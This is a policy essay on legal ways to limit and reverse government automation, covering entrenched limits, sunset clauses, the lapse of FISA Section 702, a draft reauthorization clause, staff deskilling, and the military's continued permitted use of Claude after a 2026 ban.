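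Posner and Vermeule want to abandon the traditional rule. The argument of theirs that best supports AI limits comes from the closing of American military bases. Members of Congress could all agree that some bases had to close, but each expected to give in to constituents if a local base was on the list. They could all gain by committing themselves beforehand. Legislators might similarly agree that people should decide whether to refuse benefits, while each expects to support an exception when an agency back home asks for one. The base-closing process worked by handing the choice to a body outside Congress, but it was only weak entrenchment because a majority could still have repealed it.

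Opponents of entrenchment object that every legislature has equal authority. Posner and Vermeule reply that if each may bind its successors, all have the same power, and that earlier legislatures always constrain later ones anyway. They also point to sunset clauses, which nobody thinks unconstitutional even though they stop a later legislature from keeping a law by doing nothing. But a majority can re-enact an expired law, whereas it can't repeal an entrenched one. Posner and Vermeule say this objection begs the question, because it assumes that a majority is entitled to get its way by passing a law. It does, but most people who believe in majority rule would accept that assumption.

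The nineteenth-century jurist Thomas Cooley feared that legislatures would entrench one subject after another until their successors had nothing left to decide. Posner and Vermeule answer that changes in technology, society and politics keep raising new questions for later legislatures to decide. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because a legislature that entrenches a rule about "software" today may settle questions about later systems that none of its members considered.

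The traditional rule also has defenders. Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, replied directly to Posner and Vermeule, as did Sterk (2003). Sterk objects that Posner and Vermeule's argument is incoherent because they claim an entrenched statute binds later legislatures but take no position on whether courts should enforce it. This omission is at least a practical problem. If the legislature repealed the caseworkers' rule by 51 votes to 49 and judges declined to intervene, the agency would follow the newer law and start automating.

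Sterk also objects that entrenchment is unfair to later generations, a complaint that goes back to Thomas Jefferson and that the philosopher Jeremy Waldron has also made. Sterk adds that interest groups could use entrenchment to lock in a temporary victory. California's Proposition 22 illustrates that risk, although voters rather than legislators approved it, in 2020. Sponsored by Uber, Lyft and other app companies, it lets the companies treat their drivers as contractors, and legislators need a seven-eighths vote in each house to amend it. An AI company with a favourable majority could likewise try to entrench a right to automate.

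Laws can become hard to repeal without any special voting rule. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call this functional entrenchment and question whether there is good reason for legal rules to restrict only formal entrenchment. Social Security, the US pension programme, is an ordinary statute, but millions of people would punish a party that abolished it. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) notes that people widely regard some framework statutes, such as the Sherman Antitrust Act, as practically unamendable.

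This weakens the idea that majority rule treats both sides of the automation question equally. Once the agency has sold its offices and let its caseworkers go, automation is functionally entrenched even if the law still allows a simple majority to end it. A limit on automation gets less of this protection, because the people who benefit from the limit are scattered and may not notice the benefit. That is a reason to want formal protection for the limit, but it does not make courts more likely to honour such protection in a statute. An American drafter who needs the two-thirds requirement to hold should put it in a constitution.

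### How long constitutions last

Even constitutions are often short-lived. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 new constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006, of which only 192 were still in force. The mean lifespan was 17 years. They estimate that half of constitutions end within 18 years and that 19% last to 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives 19 years as the age by which half have ended.

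The average lifespan of a constitution varies a lot by region. Elkins and colleagues found means of about 10 years in Africa, 12 in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe. The legal scholar Jones, grouping Western Europe with the United States and Canada, found a mean of 43. But a clause can outlive its constitution because drafters copy from the old text. Across 92 features, the correlation between new constitutions and the ones they replaced was 0.53.

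Constitutions that were easier to amend lasted longer. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. Their explanation is that a leader who finds the constitution in the way will amend it if that is easy, and otherwise may discard it. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got amendments that let them run again, and their countries' constitutions survived.

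An AI limit will not necessarily last longer if it is easy to amend. Brazil, Argentina and Colombia kept their constitutions but not their bans on re-election, and a designer of an AI limit cares about whether the clause survives. The finding does suggest that entrenchment can only achieve so much, because past some point, making amendment harder encourages people to go around the constitution. Few governments would replace a whole constitution to automate a benefits agency, but they might if the limit covered defence or most of the economy.

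In democracies, constitutions also lasted longer if they were ratified by a referendum or an elected convention, but in autocracies public ratification made no such difference. Elkins and colleagues think a widely respected text gives people a shared standard for recognizing a violation, so each can expect others to join in resisting it. This is a reason to put an AI limit to the voters even where the law doesn't require it, although the data concern whole constitutions rather than single clauses.

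Studies of amendment difficulty cast doubt on how much the formal threshold matters. Ginsburg and Melton, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), found that the amendment rule predicts constitutional change less well than a country's "amendment culture", measured by how often the country amended its previous constitution. This measure is crude. As *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out, it bases American amendment culture on the Articles of Confederation, which nobody ever amended and which the Constitution replaced in the 1780s. But the idea is plausible. The same article lists Germany's constitution among the hardest to amend, yet German lawmakers have amended it more than 60 times since 1949. Lepore (2024), in *The Philosophy of Amendment*, considers the US Constitution effectively unamendable since 1971, although the formal rule hasn't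 changed, and blames much of this on political polarization. The 5% in the table is therefore as much a guess about a country's politics as about its voting rule.

### Two American proposals

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. According to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026), the amendment would go into Article IV, which governs the legislature, and would invalidate any law made in breach of it. Two-thirds of both houses would have to approve it before it went to voters, and neither house had voted on it when NPR published its report that day. Krell said she chose an amendment over a bill because it has to go to the voters, and she hopes it will prompt a wider conversation about the role of AI.

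Lawmakers could still use AI to do research and to compare and summarize laws. Krell did not explain how anyone would tell whether AI had replaced a human decision. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that a restriction like this has to be precise about "what it is that can't be used by whom". The coverage leaves the scope unclear, since NPR's headline describes an attempt to stop AI from writing laws, while Krell says the amendment wouldn't completely ban AI from drafting.

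Suppose a legislator asks a model for a formula to decide who qualifies for housing aid, changes one number and puts the formula in a bill that passes 70 to 10. A landlord who dislikes the law sues to void it. All 80 voters were human, but perhaps none could explain the formula. If human votes are enough to satisfy the amendment, it forbids almost nothing. If they aren't, a judge has to investigate what the legislators understood, and thousands of tenants could lose their aid because of how somebody wrote the bill.

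Article IV already contains a rule that is much easier to apply. In most cases, legislators may not pass a bill unless its final text has been online for at least 72 hours, which anyone can check. A workable version of Krell's amendment would need a similarly observable test, such as a public record of which systems and people drafted each section. It could also send the law back for another vote after a first breach, before a court could void it.

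Minnesota's SF 4114 would have added a sentence to the state constitution excluding artificial intelligence from its right to free speech. The amendment would not have reserved any decision for people, but it matters indirectly for delegation because a company can challenge a limit on its AI as a restriction on speech. *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Senator Erin Maye Quade, cited Character.AI, which had argued in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. A federal court ruled against that argument, and the parties later settled. SF 4114 would have entrenched the state's freedom to regulate by preventing such challenges from succeeding under the state constitution. A company could still have invoked the First Amendment to the US Constitution,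 which a state cannot amend.

Critics thought the wording was too broad. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, argued that AI is a tool people use to express themselves and that they keep their rights when they use it. The proposed sentence doesn't make clear whether a leaflet that a resident writes with a chatbot's help is the resident's speech or the AI's. A court could reasonably protect the resident, but clearer wording would have avoided the question.

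The proposal did not reach the voters. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4114* (2026) would have put it to a vote at the 2026 general election, and the bill went to the Senate's Judiciary and Public Safety committee on 4 March. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Constitutional amendments* page lists only one amendment on the November ballot, which concerns school funding. Supporters would have to start again in the new legislature, which convenes on 12 January 2027.

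### How an entrenched limit can fail

Courts can change what a limit means without changing its text. *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* notes that many scholars see new rules of American constitutional law emerging without formal amendment. Elkins and colleagues treat amendment and judicial reinterpretation as partial substitutes, so making a limit harder to amend puts more pressure on judges to adapt it. A judge has a strong reason to hold that a human vote always counts as a human decision if that would save a popular housing law. Judges in the next case would cite that ruling, and a signature would be enough to satisfy Krell's amendment.

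More detailed wording leaves judges less room for interpretation, but detail about technology goes out of date. Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs. Elkins and colleagues found that longer constitutions lasted slightly longer, though they had expected the opposite because of problems like this. This suggests that a drafter can include a definition or two, provided they describe what happens to people, such as losing a benefit, rather than how the software works.

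The restricted work can also move to private firms, because an entrenched rule about how legislators work does not bind lobbyists. NPR reports that interest groups already write bills that lawmakers adopt with few changes. The company FiscalNote sells an AI platform that helps with drafting and predicts whether bills will pass. Under Krell's amendment, a trade association could have a model write a bill and hand it to a member who has never used AI. The public would then know less about how the law came about than if the member had used the model openly. Nobody has shown that a limit on AI in lawmaking would cause such a shift, because no such limit has been in force.

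The benefits agency could do something similar by hiring a contractor to "assess" claims and treating every negative assessment as final. A limit on the decision itself would prevent this better than a limit on a named agency: "No one may lose a public benefit unless a caseworker employed by the state has decided the claim." But this clause covers only public benefits, so it would not apply to insurers' refusals if the state replaced its scheme with subsidized private insurance.

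Entrenchment protects mistakes as well as good rules. Suppose the software in the earlier example really would halve the error rate on refusals, sparing 1,000 people a year from a wrong decision, and that the legislature meets annually. With a 30% chance of repeal each session, the caseworkers' rule lasts a little over three sessions on average and leads to about 3,300 wrong decisions that the software would have prevented. With a 5% chance, it lasts 20 sessions and leads to 20,000. These numbers are too pessimistic if legislators agree on repeal more readily when there is good evidence of a mistake than when they are tempted to save money. The case for a supermajority depends heavily on that difference, and an industry with money to spend on favourable studies will try to make a repeal that saves money look like the correction of a mistake.

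Even when a correction passes, it may be too small. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* argues that entrenchment makes the changes that do pass incremental. Suppose nine legislators are considering whether to raise a 40% cap on automated decisions, and the highest caps they would accept are 40, 40, 45, 50, 70, 80, 90, 100 and 100%. Five would accept 70%, which is enough for a simple majority. A two-thirds majority needs six, and the highest cap that six would accept is 50%. If 70% is the right figure, the new cap is much too low. If the original 40% was right, supporters of automation can seek another ten points whenever they gain a vote, and the cap rises in the small steps it was meant to prevent.

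One compromise is to entrench the principle that a caseworker decides refusals and leave the percentages, sample sizes and audit methods to ordinary law. Legislators could then correct a badly chosen number quickly. But they could also use those details to weaken the limit, so the entrenched text should at least define "caseworker" and "refusal".

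## Sunset clauses and mandatory reauthorization: making continuation need a vote

When lawmakers can't yet tell whether automation will work, a permission that expires is more useful to them than an entrenched limit. They can let a benefits agency use automated software for a few years, then require its supporters to win another vote to keep it. But legislators often renew permissions out of habit, and agencies can keep using a power after it has legally expired.

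### From authorization to expiry

Suppose a legislature with four-year terms authorizes the agency to automate 80,000 claims a year for four years. For three years the agency runs the software while an auditor collects evidence. In the fourth year the auditor reports, a committee reviews the report, and the legislature votes. If it votes yes, the authorization continues for another four years. If it votes no or does nothing, the authorization ends and the claims go back to caseworkers.

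Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that deciding in stages gives lawmakers better information. With a temporary law, they can see the effects before committing themselves instead of having to guess them. A shorter term lets lawmakers act sooner but on less evidence. With a one-year term, the committee would be judging a few months of data. By the end of a ten-year term, the agency might have replaced the software several times, so the legislature would be voting on a system it had never authorized. Three to five years seems about right for routine claims, provided a major change to the software triggers an earlier vote.

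The evidence also has to include a comparison. *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (Ranchordás, 2014) examines experimental laws, which apply a new rule to some people or places for a limited time so that lawmakers can evaluate it. Under such a law, the agency could automate in ten randomly chosen offices and leave ten others unchanged. If errors fell by a fifth in both groups, the software would not explain the drop. However, people with identical claims would be treated differently depending on where they live. That is easier to defend if the experiment is short and someone does evaluate it.

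A sunset clause requires supporters of automation to win a vote to continue it, but the statute should also say who bears the burden of proof. Suppose an auditor checks 2,000 decisions by software and 2,000 by caseworkers, and finds errors in 4% of the software's and 5% of the caseworkers'. With samples of that size, the gap could easily be due to chance. The agency could not show that its software makes fewer errors, and opponents could not show that it makes more, so whichever side bears the burden of proof would fail to meet it. With the same error rates, samples of about 3,300 each would meet the usual 95% standard of statistical significance. The agency should bear the burden because it holds the data and can pay for a larger sample, and anything it fails to hand over should count against it.

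### What became of the state sunset laws

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, with backing from Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government. The law set dates on which regulatory bodies, many of them licensing boards, would cease to exist unless legislators renewed them. Within about five years, some three dozen states had sunset laws, but by 1990 about a dozen had repealed or suspended them. Legislators in those dozen states had found that reviews took a lot of time and money and rarely abolished a sizable body. In Colorado's first round, the legislature abolished only a few small boards, and the reviews cost far more than those boards had been spending.

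Texas has kept its programme going since 1977, with a permanent commission and staff to do the reviews. Its legislature has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred the work of about 50 more. It has also rewritten the rules of many agencies it kept, so counting only abolitions understates the programme's effect.

Expiry dates can also let legislators use essential services as leverage in unrelated disputes. In 2017, Texas legislators went home without renewing five licensing agencies, including the board that licenses doctors, during a fight over other bills, one of which concerned which toilets transgender people could use. The governor called a special session, and the legislature then renewed the agencies. If the benefits agency's authority had been expiring that summer, the same fight could have affected its claimants.

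Lobbyists get another chance at each renewal. Kysar (2006) argues in *The Sun Also Rises* that expiring tax breaks help legislators extract campaign contributions from the people who benefit. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. A company that sold software to the benefits agency would have a similar reason to contribute before every vote.

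Adler and Walker (2020), in *Delegation and Time*, worry more about powers that Congress never revisits. Agencies then apply old statutes to problems that the legislators who passed them did not have in mind, as when American regulators used the Clean Air Act, last overhauled in 1990, against greenhouse gases. Adler and Walker want Congress to return to regular reauthorization, with expiry dates to give it a reason to act. This argument applies strongly to AI, because permission granted in 2020 to use "software" covers systems that nobody could have evaluated then.

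But an expiry date does little if the funding continues. Congress spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on programmes whose authorizations have lapsed, including the one for veterans' medical care, which expired in 1998. The benefits agency could treat a software line in the annual budget as permission to continue.

### The arithmetic of routine renewal

If a system has a 95% chance of renewal at each review, its chance of surviving five reviews is about 77% (0.95^5). At 80%, it is about 33%.

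| Chance of renewal at each review | Survives 1 review | Survives 5 reviews | Survives 10 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 11% |

With a review every four years, five reviews take 20 years. The table assumes that the system's chance of surviving each review stays the same, but that chance will probably rise as the agency comes to depend on the system. If it rose from 80% at the first review to 85%, 90%, 95% and then 99%, the system's chance of surviving all five would be 58% instead of 33%.

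A high renewal rate doesn't prove that the reviews are a formality, because most of the systems may deserve renewal. But suppose an auditor estimates that one system in five does more harm than good. If legislators end only one in twenty, they remove at most a quarter of the harmful ones at each review.

Reviewing systems one at a time also does little to control the total. Suppose the agency adds two systems between reviews and the legislature ends 5% of the existing ones at each review. The total grows towards 40, where 5% is two systems and endings match additions. If the legislature ends 20% each time instead, the total levels off at 10. In both cases legislators have reviewed every system, perhaps carefully, without deciding how many they want.

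### Section 702 expires and the surveillance continues

The best recent example of a sunset that ran out is the one on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let American intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also pick up messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and the FBI can search them without a warrant.

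Congress enacted section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new date at every renewal. Congress has generally made its changes to the law at these renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the 2024 renewal combined a two-year term with 56 reforms. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law says this was the shortest extension so far, and that the Senate passed it shortly after midnight, when the old authority had been due to expire.

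Two years later, legislators still disagreed about whether the reforms had worked. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites FBI figures in which searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. But Representative Jamie Raskin, the Democrat who led the opposition in the House debate, said that the FBI had got round the new safeguards and had no idea how many searches it ran, according to the Congressional Record (2026). He relied on a classified March 2026 opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees the programme. Two senior senators had asked the government to publish the court's order within 15 days, but it was still unpublished in early December, so the public could not check Raskin's claims against it.

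The authority was due to expire on 20 April 2026. A group of conservative Republicans refused to renew it unchanged, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that Congress settled on a ten-day extension. *Public Law 119-87* (2026) then moved the date from 30 April to 12 June. Raskin said that Democrats had agreed to both extensions so that the House leadership could negotiate, but that the Speaker never contacted them.

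By early June there were signs of progress towards a three-year renewal of section 702 with moderate reforms, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally supported section 702 refused to renew it as long as Pulte was Trump's choice.

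On 10 June, House Republicans brought up a bill to extend the authority to 2 July. Raskin said they had drafted it about an hour earlier. They used a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and requires two-thirds of the votes. The next day the House rejected the bill by 198 votes to 218, with seven Democrats in favour and 19 Republicans against, as reported in Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The bill needed 278 votes to pass. Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June, along with the rest of Title VII of the act.

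The surveillance continued through *grandfathering*, which lets permissions granted before an expiry date remain valid after it. Each year the court approves a certification that sets the terms of collection, and the *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* provides that any order or directive in force at repeal "shall continue in effect" until it expires. The court had approved the latest certification on 17 March 2026, so collection could continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after Congress let the power lapse.

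Some legislators doubted that communications companies would keep cooperating. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that nobody had tested the theory in court. That may have been true of section 702's own transition terms, but the court had already ruled on similar ones. In 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired, Yahoo refused to obey a directive issued under it, and the court ordered the company to comply. Companies had very little reason to stop cooperating. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) says that a company that refuses risks a fine of at least $250,000 a day, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) confirms that companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits.

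In early December 2026, section 702 was still lapsed, but collection continued. The heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress in November to restore the law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense authorization bill before the new Congress takes office. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether to include it. If Congress does nothing, once the certification expires the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, supported by evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so most of that collection would probably end.

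### Transition terms decide what expiry stops

Grandfathering helped make the June vote possible. Supporters of section 702 warned that the programme would "go dark" just as the football World Cup began, but Raskin could answer that collection would continue until at least March. Without the transition terms, more members might have accepted an unchanged renewal because they feared an immediate gap. A transition period makes it easier to refuse a bad renewal, but it also delays the effect of the refusal.

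A transition period can weaken a sunset clause much more if it has no end date. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records, expired on 15 March 2020, but an exception preserved it for investigations already under way and offences that had already taken place. The Department of Justice later confirmed that the government had used the exception in a limited number of cases. The New York Times pointed out that the FBI has open-ended investigations into groups such as Al Qaeda and into Russian and Chinese spy agencies. For those targets, the expired power could last as long as the investigation.

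A few words could make the same difference at the benefits agency. Suppose its authority to automate 80,000 claims a year expires.

| Transition term | What the software may still decide | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The agency needs 160 more caseworkers at once |
| Claims received before expiry | The backlog | Probably weeks |
| Certificates issued before expiry | All 80,000 claims a year | Up to a year, if certificates last a year |
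| People already receiving benefits | Every later decision about those people | Possibly decades |

If certificates lasted a year, the agency could renew them the day before its authority expired and keep using them for almost another year. It could continue for longer if the statute copied another provision from 2008. When Congress replaced the earlier surveillance law, it let old authorizations stay in force past their expiry dates while the court considered applications for new ones. An agency with that protection could gain time by filing an application, and would gain more if the court was slow to decide.

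A better transition would reduce the automation in steps. If the annual limit on automated claims fell by 20,000 every three months, the agency would need 40 more caseworkers each time instead of 160 at once. Legislators could refuse renewal without causing a crisis, and the refusal would start to take effect within three months.

The statute should also close off other sources of authority. A week before section 702 lapsed, two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. The Justice Department said the FBI had not used presidential powers to replace the section 215 authority it had lost, but a legislature should not have to rely on such restraint.

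Safeguards, like the review requirement in the earlier example, can also expire along with the power. The repeal of Title VII removed sections 703 and 704, which govern surveillance of Americans abroad, except where existing orders kept them in force.

### Bundled votes, short extensions and staggered dates

A renewal should have its own bill, because putting it in a larger one can make it almost impossible to oppose. The defense authorization bill, for example, typically has to pass, and it may also contain the limits on AI weapons described earlier. If the renewal of section 702 surveillance were added to that bill, a member who wanted those limits but opposed the surveillance could have a single vote on both. In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), a coalition of campaign groups objects to renewing section 702 this way.

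Timing matters for the same reason. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and Himes, who supports section 702, wanted to renew it before the new Congress met, after which it would be "a very different 702". Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that opponents led by Senator Ron Wyden were resisting any renewal before then without major reforms. An expiry date in the middle of a legislature's term would keep the decision away from members who are about to leave office.

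Members also need to be able to amend the bill. The Brennan Center complained that congressional leaders kept bringing up renewals without allowing amendments. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, explain how this can distort the result. Suppose the middle voter in the legislature wants software to decide 40% of claims and dislikes equal deviations in either direction equally. If the only alternative is expiry, or 0%, that voter will accept anything below 80%. Whoever writes the bill can therefore get almost twice as much automation as the middle voter wants. If members can propose other figures, the result should be closer to 40%.

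Short extensions let legislators avoid both reviewing a power and letting it expire. An extension can be justified when talks are close to agreement as time runs out, as they seemed to be in June. But if the power continues unchanged during the extension, its supporters lose nothing and can ask for another when it ends. Temporary bans can outlive their purpose in the same way. Allowing one extension of up to 60 days, with no new automation while it lasts, would leave time to finish a negotiation and give the agency a reason to want it finished.

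Sunset programmes usually stagger their expiry dates because reviewing everything in the same year would overload the auditor and the committees. But if the agency's four automated systems expire in four different years, legislators look at 20,000 claims at a time and never at all 80,000 together. It makes more sense to stagger the dates between agencies and give all the systems within an agency the same date. Even then, nobody votes on automation across the whole government unless the legislature schedules a separate vote on it.

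### A reauthorization clause for the benefits agency

A clause that puts these choices together could read as follows.

1. The agency may let software decide claims only under an authorization that complies with this section. All authorizations end on 30 June in the second year of each legislature's term. Neither the agency's general powers nor a budget for software counts as an authorization.
2. By the previous 30 September, the national auditor publishes each system's error rate on a random sample of claims, alongside the caseworkers' rate on similar claims. The auditor also publishes the total number of claims that software decides and its growth since the first authorization. The agency must show that each system makes fewer errors than caseworkers, and missing data count against it.
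3. The legislature votes first on this sentence, in a bill on no other subject: "Software may decide up to [number] of the agency's claims a year." Members may propose other numbers. If no number wins a majority, every authorization ends.
4. The legislature then votes separately on each system. The systems it authorizes may not together decide more claims than the total allows.
5. The legislature may extend the authorizations once, for up to 60 days. During the extension, the agency may not add a system or automate more claims.
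6. When an authorization ends, the number of claims the system may decide falls by a quarter of its former level every three months, reaching zero after a year. No certificate, contract or pending application prolongs this period.
7. The rule that only a caseworker may refuse a claim does not expire.

The vote on the total addresses the problem of the three voters who approved each step separately and all ended up worse off. Under this clause, they would reject the three steps together before voting on any one of them. They would also reject a total of one step if they didn't know which step it would be, because each would expect to lose a third of a point. The legislature still needs the separate votes, because if it voted only on the total, it could let a bad system through among several good ones.

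Voting on the total first won't necessarily produce less automation. *The Budget Process and the Size of the Budget* (Ferejohn and Krehbiel, 1987) found that legislatures that fix a total before dividing it do not always spend less than those that add up separate decisions, because members choose the total with the later votes in mind. Legislators could also raise the limit from 80,000 claims to 90,000 and then 100,000, with each increase looking harmless, so the auditor reports growth since the first authorization and not just since the last vote.

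If the clause is in an ordinary statute, a later legislature could override any part of it by a simple majority, for example by passing a second extension or putting the renewal in the annual budget. The expiry and the gradual wind-down are harder to evade unnoticed, because they take effect if legislators do nothing. The rules on separate bills and extensions need more protection. The legislature could put them in its standing rules, so that any member can object to a bill that breaks them, though a majority could still vote the objection down. Only a constitutional provision would let a court strike down a renewal bundled into another bill.

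## Keeping the ability to switch the system off

The reauthorization clause lets legislators end the benefits agency's automation by doing nothing, but few would dare if claimants then had to wait a year for their money. Legislators can realistically refuse renewal only while the agency has a *fallback*, meaning the staff, skills, records and equipment that people need to do the work without the automated system. An agency can lose its fallback without deciding to, because much of the saving from automation comes from not replacing people who leave.

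### How long the agency can go between reviews

Suppose the agency stops hiring caseworkers when it starts to automate, 15% of them leave each year, and software takes over their claims. Of the original 400, 289 remain after two years, 209 after four and 109 after eight. If the legislature then refuses renewal, the agency has to recruit, and recruits take 18 months to train. Meanwhile each remaining caseworker goes on deciding 500 claims a year. After *t* years of automation, the backlog by the time the recruits are ready is

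400 × (1 − 0.85^t) × 500 × 1.5

which comes to about 83,000 claims after two years, 143,000 after four and 218,000 after eight.

When fully staffed, the agency decides 200,000 claims a year, so a backlog of 100,000 means a wait of about six months. If that is the longest wait the public will tolerate, the agency can be at most 133 caseworkers short, a third of its original staff. It reaches that shortage after about two and a half years, so the four-year interval in the reauthorization clause looks too long.

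The formula assumes that claims arrive at a steady rate, that nobody works overtime, that the software stops on the day its authority ends, and that recruits decide no claims until they finish training. It also assumes that no further caseworkers leave during those 18 months, which is optimistic. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| | Backlog if refused after 2 years | After 4 years | After 8 years | Longest interval that keeps the backlog under 100,000 |
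|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 83,000 | 143,000 | 218,000 | 2.5 years |
| Caseworkers keep leaving during the 18 months | 108,000 | 161,000 | 227,000 | 1.8 years |
| Software winds down over a year | 49,000 | 84,000 | 127,000 | 5.2 years |
| A simpler program decides 50,000 claims a year | 8,000 | 68,000 | 143,000 | 5.4 years |
| Agency never drops below 267 caseworkers | 83,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | No limit |

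The third row follows the reauthorization clause, under which the automated share falls by a quarter every three months. This makes the four-year interval barely workable. If caseworkers also keep leaving, the backlog is about 101,000. The simpler program in the fourth row, which might be an old rules-based system that approves obvious cases, helps a lot. But a legislature that refused renewal because it distrusted automation might not want that program either.

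Training time matters as much as staffing. If recruits needed nine months of training instead of 18, the original interval would grow from two and a half years to nearly seven.

The backlog also remains once the agency is back to 400 trained caseworkers, because they can decide claims only as fast as new ones arrive. Clearing 100,000 claims in two years would take another 100 caseworkers.

If switching the system off would be disruptive, legislators will accept more automation to keep it running. In the earlier example, the middle voter in the legislature wanted software to decide 40% of claims and would accept anything below 80% to avoid expiry. If that voter dislikes the backlog that expiry would cause as much as another 15 percentage points of unwanted automation, the limit rises to 95%. A supplier who knows the size of the backlog can likewise charge more.

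### Whether the remaining staff can still do the work

The discussion so far has assumed that the remaining caseworkers keep all their old speed and judgement. The most direct recent evidence against this comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. It covered only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

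The drop is striking because these were experienced doctors. But the study was observational, and a change in patients or workload could explain part of it. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may have become less attentive when working alone rather than less able. That difference matters to an agency that has to switch its software off on a fixed date, mainly because attention should return faster than skill. If working with the software made caseworkers a fifth slower when they worked without it, the longest safe interval would fall from two and a half years to just over one.

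Some skills survive a lack of practice better than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. A caseworker might likewise remember how to fill in the forms but miss the detail that makes a claim unusual.

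Recruits may never learn the work properly in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. The quiz didn't measure what people would remember a year later, but the results give the agency a reason to train recruits on files that the software hasn't processed.

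The closest case to a benefits office is an accounting firm that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. Its staff had relied on their software's automated functions for years and were still accountable for work they no longer understood well. One firm doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests that counting the staff on the payroll will overstate how well an office could work without its system, since all those accountants would have been counted.

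Knowledge can also end up with the supplier. The US Government Accountability Office (2023), in *F-35 Aircraft*, found that military mechanics lacked technical data they needed to maintain the F-35 fighter, after the Defense Department had left much of the work to contractors. Hiring more mechanics would not by itself have solved this problem. Only about 55% of the aircraft were fit to fly a mission in March 2023, partly because of maintenance problems.

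### Claude in the Iran war

In 2026 the US military had to remove Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, at short notice after a government-wide ban. First-hand reporting confirms that Claude went on processing targets in the war with Iran after the ban. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, writes that it was "too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove". If true, this would be the clearest example so far of a government that could not switch a system off, but the reporting supports a weaker explanation.

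Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, and Claude became the first AI model on the military's classified networks. The two sides then fell out because Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The United States attacked Iran that weekend, and two sources confirmed to CBS News that the military had used Claude in the attack and was still using it (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*).

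That report, which Abiri cites, mentions an estimate that replacing Claude could take three months or longer, but doesn't say that removal was impossible. The order required most agencies to stop at once, PBS reported, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase out technology already embedded in military platforms. So the military was using Claude with permission, much as surveillance continued under old certificates after section 702 lapsed.

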